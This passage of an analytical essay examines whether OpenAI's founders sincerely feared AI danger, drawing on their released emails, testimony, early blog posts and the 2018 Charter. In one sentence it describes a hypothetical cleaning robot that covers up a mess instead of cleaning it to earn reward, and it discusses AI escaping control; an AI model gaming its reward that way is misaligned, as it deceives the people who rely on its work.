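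The other two changes count against the reading. The founders softened the fear when they edited for the public, as they had in the opening of the launch post. If they had been using fear to win support, they should have added more of it.

The dangers they listed were also becoming standard. Brockman, in *The OpenAI Mission*, an essay on his blog, gave the same three in almost the same words: misspecified goals, malicious users and an economy out of control. He also argued for starting early because powerful systems are hard to change after deployment, as the struggle to add security to the Internet shows. This is better than almost all the safety reasoning in the private messages. But Brockman must have worked it out somewhere, and the released emails don't show him doing it, so the difference may not mean that the founders saved their reasoning for the public.

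Nonprofit Quarterly's *Human Centered Open AI Gives Up Nonprofit Status* (2019) mocked the announcement the day it came out, telling readers to "never fear" because OpenAI's intentions were pure. Musk's only recorded response was to ask Altman to be explicit that Musk had no financial interest in the new company.

### Did safety talk pay?

The founders knew that looking good was valuable. On the September 2017 call about a for-profit company, in the notes that OpenAI published, Musk said that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground", and called this "absolutely vital". Brockman later called the moral high ground their biggest tool. A reputation for good intentions could be worth a lot of money, too. On September 22, 2017, according to Zilis, Altman said that a donor named Holden was annoyed by the for-profit plan and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman suggested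 a figure of $100 million. (This was presumably Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and was on OpenAI's board by 2019.)

But most of these messages are about being a charity, being open, or being on humanity's side. Musk worried about how it would look to stop being a nonprofit. According to Zilis, the donor also cared about the legal form. Safety itself appears as useful in only two places: Brockman's January 2018 email and Altman's plan to delay the regulation letter until the lab was running. The messages therefore support the fourth step of the argument well for moral talk in general, but poorly for safety.

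Even a clear benefit wouldn't show that the founders were insincere. A surgeon earns more by operating, and she may still be right that her patient needs an operation. To find out whether the money affects her judgment, we would look at what she recommends when operating would earn her nothing or lose her money.

A few of the founders' proposals would have worked against their own interests. In November 2015, Altman privately proposed to one person a rule that would have let the board block a release he wanted. The rule never made it into the bylaws, which supports the skeptics' argument. But the promise to stop competing and the offer to merge with another lab, even if investors got nothing, were later published.

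The company's profit limit capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could still take out $1 billion. A year earlier, according to Zilis, Altman had been considering a cap of 50 times. Like the promise to stop competing, the cap was a real sacrifice only for someone who expected AGI to make the company enormously valuable.

Public promises also gave critics something to quote. Musk built much of his lawsuit on what the founders had said OpenAI was for. When Altman published new principles for the company in April 2026, heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) compared them with the 2018 Charter. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reported that the new principles no longer mention stepping aside for another project. People who write for publication know that critics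 may quote them, so a draft is some evidence of what they were willing to be held to. Leaving the promise out in 2026 also suggests that somebody at OpenAI thought it had a drawback, since a promise made only for show would have been easier to keep.

Reporters have overstated the importance of another change, the removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement. Gioino (2026) reported the removal in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, traced the wording through the yearly filings and found that the 2024 version is a single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. But Altman's 2018 Charter draft opens with nearly the same sentence and doesn't mention safety until the next one. The shorter statement is weak evidence that OpenAI had stopped caring about safety, and even weaker evidence that its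 founders didn't care about it in 2015.

### Believing what suits you

Another view, between sincerity and pretence, is that the founders believed in the danger and reasoned from it toward conclusions that suited them. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. People who do it aren't lying, but they scrutinize arguments against what they want more closely than arguments for it.

One commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* holds this view, and thinks that Musk, and probably Altman, believe they are doing the best thing for humanity. Another suspects that if Larry Page had taken safety more seriously, Musk would have found some other fault with Google that required him to build AGI himself. This commenter predicts that, if so, we should find surprisingly little sincere interest in joining someone else's project to improve it.

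The archive mostly fits the prediction. It contains no reply to Hassabis's January 2016 request for counterarguments, and nobody in it suggests working with DeepMind on safety or funding safety research there. Zilis later proposed hiring Hassabis away from DeepMind. The Charter's promise to assist another lab is the exception, but it applied only in circumstances that hadn't yet arisen.

The founders' conclusions also tended to be convenient, since each man had other reasons to want what he recommended. Altman concluded in 2015 that he should start a lab because AI was dangerous. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should share less, but only once openness was no longer helping it recruit. Musk testified that he had wanted a majority to make sure the company went in the right direction. In 2022 Altman used safety to defend the structure that had brought in Microsoft's money.

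Any one of these cases could be a coincidence, since the safe choice is sometimes also the profitable one, but several together are more suspicious. The clearest counterexample is "Honest Thoughts", in which Sutskever and Brockman argued against a deal they had been about to accept, which would have made them rich if the company succeeded. But they were reasoning about one man's power, and no message about alignment goes so directly against its writer's interests.

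### Telling motivated reasoning from pretence

People who are pretending together to worry about safety have to coordinate, so at some point one of them is likely to tell another that the danger is exaggerated but worth mentioning, or that a paragraph on safety will appeal to recruits. People who have talked themselves into believing in the danger would have no need to send such messages.

No released message shows a founder admitting to another that he doesn't believe in the danger. This absence is stronger evidence than most gaps in the record, because opposing lawyers were looking for such an admission. Musk's lawyers had hundreds of pages of Brockman's journal and were trying to prove deceit, so an entry in which he called safety a show would have helped their case. OpenAI's lawyers had just as much reason to look for an admission by Musk. The closest thing to come out was that he had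 called the safety team "jackasses", which expresses contempt for some colleagues rather than disbelief in the risk.

Musk's lawyers found that Brockman had worried in his journal about lying to Musk over the nonprofit. This makes a long-running pretence about safety less likely in his case, though it doesn't prove that he was honest.

The founders' private response to Hassabis also looks more like belief in safety than a public justification. Sutskever was writing only to three colleagues, and if safety had been only for show, he could have ignored the objection or drafted a rebuttal for the press. Instead, he restated it fairly and accepted half of it, but put off the inconvenient half, roughly as someone engaged in motivated reasoning would.

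Altman's motives are harder to determine. All three of his private safety arguments in the archive were made to Musk, who was known to fear AI and, in 2015, was the person Altman most needed to win over. In Brockman's notes of his conversation with Altman and Sutskever on November 6, 2017, Altman talks about Musk, Tesla and the lab's legal form, but not about safety. Farrow told WNYC Studios that Altman very often works out what the other person wants and tells them that he wants it too. Farrow doesn't think this is especially Machiavellian, and said Altman talks about the deep roots of being a people pleaser. If Farrow is right, Altman may have meant what he wrote to Musk when he wrote it, but thought little about it when talking to others. However, Altman cut the safety point from the message he finally sent Musk in October 2022, which someone appealing to Musk's fears would not do.

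Statements about safety are better evidence when the audience would rather not hear them, and OpenAI made at least one such statement to its investors. According to its 2019 announcement, the documents that investors signed began with a big purple box, and every investor agreed that the Charter came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake. OpenAI had little reason to warn investors so prominently unless it thought it might act on the warning, though the warning may also have protected it from lawsuits and appealed to investors who liked the mission.

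More messages of this kind would help settle the matter. They could show what Altman told Microsoft in 2019 about the board's power to put safety ahead of profit, and whether he raised it himself or waited until Microsoft asked. They could also show who at OpenAI argued for holding back GPT-2, and whether any founder supported them before the press took notice. Comments on early drafts of the Charter might be the most useful. If the founders argued over whether a two-year trigger was too strict, they expected to have to obey it. If they discussed only how the promise would sound to recruits, the skeptics are probably right about it.

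## The argument that shared safety premises went unstated

There is a more charitable explanation of the founders' silence. They may seldom have written about danger because they all took it for granted. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Before they founded OpenAI, the founders already agreed that AI could be catastrophic.
2. People rarely restate what everyone in a conversation accepts.
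3. Several of the private messages make sense only if both writer and reader assumed the danger.
4. So founders who were sincerely worried would have left much the same record.

If every step of this argument is right, the founders' silence about safety can't count against them, because worried and indifferent founders would have written similar emails. In the formula for arguments from silence, this lowers *w*, the chance that someone with a real concern writes it down. But the argument doesn't show that the founders were worried. Evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, and the best of it predates the company.

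### What the founders said before OpenAI

On August 3, 2014, Musk told his Twitter followers to read *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and called AI "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, quotes a second tweet from that day. In it, Musk hoped that people weren't just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do.)

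Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, reported that Musk called AI possibly the "biggest existential threat" in a talk at MIT that October. A longer extract in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, published by CSER, a Cambridge research center on such risks, shows him leaning toward national and perhaps international regulation.

The program in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Musk and Bostrom as speakers in the same session of a private conference that January. The session's questions included whether "friendly AI" was possible. Sutskever, then at Google, attended, as did Hassabis, who had helped organize the conference. Musk, Sutskever and Hassabis, all founders of labs that would become rivals, also signed the institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial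 Artificial Intelligence*, which includes the line "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

The signatures are weak evidence of fear, because the wording was mild enough that Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI lab, also signed. His boss, Zuckerberg, later called Musk's fears hysterical. Musk's donation is better evidence, because it paid for other people's research and wouldn't give him control of a lab. He gave the institute $10 million that month for research on keeping AI beneficial (Galef, 2015, *January 2015 Newsletter*).

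Altman explained his view at greater length in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, an early 2015 blog post. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the subject. He wrote that a machine wouldn't need to hate people to kill them. Most goals can use resources that people are using, so a machine pursuing some other goal might remove people much as they wash bacteria off their hands. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had learned that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted. He also wrote that progress could look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical".

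None of the 85 messages in the email archive explains misalignment this well. Altman published the post about three months before he first emailed Musk about a lab. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) covered the follow-up post in the first week of March. The two posts also include some of what his email left out. He thought someone would very likely build such a machine eventually, and that what happened with the first one would be very important. A reader who knew the posts would not have needed an introduction to his question about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI.

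Altman's posts don't contain the rest of the case for OpenAI, though. He wanted governments to slow down "the bad guys" and speed up the good ones, and he didn't suggest that worried people should start another lab.

A commenter on *[Linkpost] Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* points out that Altman wrote the 2015 posts before he had a financial or reputational stake in AGI. That makes them better evidence of his beliefs than anything he published as a founder of OpenAI, although a skeptic could say they were also a good way to interest Musk.

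There is much less evidence about Brockman. He isn't among the letter's prominent signatories or in the conference photograph, so the case for a premise shared before the launch depends on the evidence about Musk, Altman and Sutskever.

Musk gives a simpler account of the lab's origin. He testified in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favors humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. If that date is right, the insult can't have led to OpenAI, because Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan for the lab on June 24. The biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, which fits Musk's account better. On either date, Musk was arguing with a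 friend about whether machines would replace people, and he had no lab to recruit for.

### Why people leave out what they agree on

The philosopher Paul Grice thought that people in a conversation generally follow certain maxims, including the maxim of quantity, which is to say as much as the conversation requires and no more. What it requires depends on their common ground, the information that they presume they share. Stalnaker (2002), who developed the idea, traces the term to Grice's lectures.

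Two parents whose daughter has a severe peanut allergy might text each other all day about shopping and school but almost never write that peanuts could kill her. They can just write "Get the other brand" because they both know why. Someone who counted how often their texts mentioned the danger might conclude that the allergy hardly worried them.

This works only because each parent knows that the other knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* illustrates the point with a woman who emails two men separately to say she'll be in town. Both men then know, but her visit isn't common ground between them. It would be if she had sent them a joint email. Musk's tweets and Altman's posts were public, so each man could presume that the other knew his views. According to Roytburg, they had also spent weeks discussing their fears of AI in the hands of companies like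 Google.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* explains that when one person asserts something and the others accept it, later conversation can take it for granted. Altman stated that safety should be a first-class requirement, and Musk replied "Agree on all" in June 2015. That exchange may have made the requirement a shared premise, in which case neither man needed to repeat it.

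Some of the founders' wording suggests a shared background. Sutskever wrote "hard takeoff" to three colleagues without defining it. On the September 2017 call he spoke of "friendly AGI", close to the phrase in the Puerto Rico program, and Musk evidently understood him. In "Honest Thoughts", Sutskever and Brockman compared their own mistake to that of experts who dismiss AI safety because they don't really believe they'll build AGI. This comparison would persuade only a reader who already thought those experts were wrong.

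Very few messages depend on AI being dangerous without mentioning the danger. Altman's first email does, and adding it to the 16 messages in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* that mention danger would bring the count to 17, or 20% of all the messages. Musk's warning about China would make sense for any valuable technology, as would the emails about chips and salaries if the senders only wanted to beat Google.

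The founders also often stated what they already agreed on. They all thought that Google was ahead and had far more money, and they kept saying so. Musk told Brockman in February 2016 that they had to hire the best people or lose to DeepMind, although Brockman was already trying to hire those people and hardly needed to be told. People repeat a shared belief when it's on their minds or when it gives them a reason for something. The founders constantly repeated their belief that Google was winning, but they rarely mentioned their belief that AI might escape control.

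Part of the explanation may be that DeepMind's founders accepted the danger too. Hassabis had helped organize the Puerto Rico conference and signed the letter. A belief that both labs held gave nobody a reason to prefer OpenAI, so OpenAI's founders would naturally have written about the differences they saw, such as who owned each lab and what kind of man ran it. I'd expect sincere people to do this, but it explains only the messages that compare the two labs.

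### Did they ever talk it through?

Readers argued about this in the comments beneath the archive. The commenter who thought that people discuss power by phone also concluded more broadly from similar leaks that leaders never meet to discuss rationally what they are doing and why, and that people are improvising "even at highest level". The commenter had seen no such discussion in meeting minutes, no references to an earlier one, and no requests to arrange one.

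Another commenter called this overstated, because Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence* and met Bostrom at least once in 2015, Altman had written his posts, and the founders had clearly had "lengthy, reflective discussions" from the start. In a further comment, someone complained that the book made it harder to think clearly about AI because it drew many distinctions but made few claims. If that's fair, two people could have read it and still not agreed on much.

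People who have had a long talk usually mention it later, so a lack of references to earlier talks is better evidence that none took place than silence on the subject alone. The archive does contain a couple of such references. In June 2015 Altman wrote about "the regulation letter" as something Musk already knew about, and in January 2018 Brockman recalled Musk's complaint that other labs' safety work was a fig leaf. The Puerto Rico conference is also a counterexample to the claim that such meetings never happen. Its organizers kept the media out and let nobody share a speaker's remarks without permission, so a discussion like this can easily leave no public record.

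But the conference took place eleven months before OpenAI's launch. Three days of talks could have persuaded Musk and Sutskever that AI was dangerous, but couldn't have settled what a lab that didn't yet exist should do about it. The commenter who believes the long discussions happened doesn't cite a later one that settled that question.

### What agreement doesn't settle

Two people can agree that AI might kill everyone without knowing how to align it, when to stop building it, or how much speed to give up for safety. Grice's maxim gives them a reason to leave the shared premise unstated, but an equally good reason to discuss these open questions. The parents of the allergic girl don't text each other that peanuts are dangerous, but they do text "Did you check the label?" and "Is her adrenaline pen in the bag?" They ask more often the more seriously they take the allergy.

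In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman proposed safeguards for anyone developing superhuman AI. Beyond a certain point, developers might have to work only on computers disconnected from any network, have a person approve each round of the AI's self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code. He doubted that these measures would prevent anything except accidents. He also wanted the first superhuman AI to have a built-in rule against harming humanity, but admitted that nobody knew how to build in such a rule. He thought intensive research should start immediately.

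Less than four months later, Altman sent Musk a plan for a lab that would create the first general AI. None of these safeguards is in the plan, even as a question for later. Although the two men could take the danger for granted, they couldn't do the same with safeguards that Altman himself had said might not be possible. The closest he came to raising them with Musk in the archive is the rule about dangerous releases that he proposed in November.

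Perhaps the founders said little about safety because AGI seemed too far away. Altman thought in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably decades off, and Sutskever and Brockman admitted in 2017 that they had not been seriously considering what would happen if they succeeded. I find this explanation believable, but it's a weak defense. In his first post, Altman had called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to believe such a machine would be very dangerous but assume it was never coming or definitely very far off. The explanation also doesn't account for the silence after July 2017, when Sutskever told Musk that AGI could be as little as six years away.

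### Leaving safety to the researchers

The founders may instead have divided safety research from the work of making AI more capable. Altman wrote in his second post that research on safeguards was "almost entirely separate" from that work, so he may have expected other people to do the safety research. In that case, emails between a lab's managers and its main funder are a poor place to look for technical reasoning about safety.

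Researchers did have such work to do. In June 2016, six months after OpenAI's launch, Dario Amodei and five others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned the general worry into questions that people could study with ordinary experiments. One was how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when nobody has told it that vases matter. Another was how to stop it from covering up a mess instead of cleaning it, if its reward depends on seeing no mess. When the paper came out, Amodei and two of his co-authors worked at Google, and only one of the six, John Schulman, worked at OpenAI. Altman had singled out Amodei for thanks in his 2015 post, and Amodei joined OpenAI soon after the paper appeared. The paper is good evidence that the research existed, but its Google ties are rather awkward for a lab whose founders thought Google couldn't be trusted with AI.

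A year later, in June 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which describes a method for training an AI system by asking people which of two short clips of its behavior they prefer. OpenAI later used a version of it to train ChatGPT. Sutskever sent Musk his first biweekly update that June and didn't mention this work. So the archive does miss real safety research, as the division of labor would predict. Sutskever also evidently didn't think OpenAI's main funder needed to hear about the method.

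Division of labor can't explain the other gaps. Researchers could look for ways to control a system, but the founders who wrote the emails were responsible for deciding how many such researchers to hire, when to halt a project, and whether to let a rival get ahead.

### Did they share one premise or several?

"AI is dangerous" can mean different things. In his posts, Altman worried both about a machine that was indifferent to people and about people who would misuse one. Musk talked at MIT about a demon that its summoner couldn't control, and at the trial he warned of a "Terminator" outcome, but in the emails he mostly feared what Hassabis would do with a machine that obeyed. Sutskever described a hard takeoff that began with an unscrupulous builder, and Brockman worried about a race.

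The differences matter because the remedies conflict. Scott Alexander made this point in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the essay that Hassabis later sent to Musk. He tells a story about a cheap nuclear device that blows up half the world unless its builder gets everything exactly right. The elites are pleased that no country can monopolize it, so they send instructions to every household, and within a week both halves of the world are destroyed.

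The Future of Life Institute's copy of *Should AI Be Open* includes Altman's view from an interview at the launch. Like Brockman in his *Wired* answers, Altman expected "many, many AIs" to stop the occasional bad actor. He feared a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, whether it went wrong or "Dr. Evil" got hold of it. Alexander objected that people kept discussing who would use a superintelligence "as if it were a microwave".

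People who agree only that AI is dangerous can disagree about openness, ownership and speed without noticing, because each assumes the others have the same danger in mind. Distributing AI widely, for example, protects against a dictator but not against a careless owner. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman found that Musk feared an AGI dictatorship, but apparently not one he would run himself.

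### Three tests

Founders who shared a premise about safety and founders who talked about safety mainly for show could write the same email about chips, but their emails should differ when someone challenges that premise.

| Situation | If the founders shared the premise | If safety was mainly for show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A newcomer disputes the danger | They spell out reasons they usually skip | They discuss how to answer in public |
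| A decision depends on the danger | Someone gives it as a reason, even to people who agree | They decide on other grounds |
| Acting on the danger would be costly | They argue about how much to give up | They agree easily or avoid the subject |

In April 2016 Zuckerberg, a newcomer to the discussion, disputed the danger. He said that machines would stay subservient unless "we really mess something up", and that disease and violence were much likelier to cause disasters. The obvious answer is that messing something up is the danger, and Altman had explained a year earlier how it could happen without the machine being malicious. Musk's draft reply for the *New York Times* mentioned a rude chatbot but didn't explain this. The archive contains no discussion among the founders of whether Zuckerberg had a point.

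This looks more like handling the press than explaining his reasons, but Musk was answering a newspaper and might have kept it short even if he was sincere. Sutskever's response to Hassabis in January 2016 is a fairer test because it was private. He gave his reasoning within the hour, which supports the idea that the premise was already shared, though Hassabis had questioned only OpenAI's openness, not the danger.

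In "Honest Thoughts", Sutskever and Brockman reminded Musk that OpenAI was meant to prevent an AGI dictatorship and that he was afraid Hassabis would create one. Musk already knew both, but they included these points because their case against giving him control depended on them.

So these two founders did restate a shared belief when they needed it as a reason. They gave their fear of concentrated power as a reason to refuse Musk's terms, but they never gave alignment as one.

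**Acting on the danger would require sacrifices.** The April 2018 Charter draft promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a careful rival and help it, which could have meant giving up a great deal. Musk answered "Sounds fine" when Altman sent him the draft. Two months earlier, Musk had written that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google, which made DeepMind the project OpenAI would most likely have to help. He also thought a DeepMind victory would be terrible. Anyone who believed both things and took the promise seriously should have asked whether DeepMind would count as "value-aligned".

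His answer fits better with the promise being for show than with him considering, without saying so, what keeping it would require. But he had left the board, so the others would have had to keep the promise, and no released message shows what they said about it among themselves.
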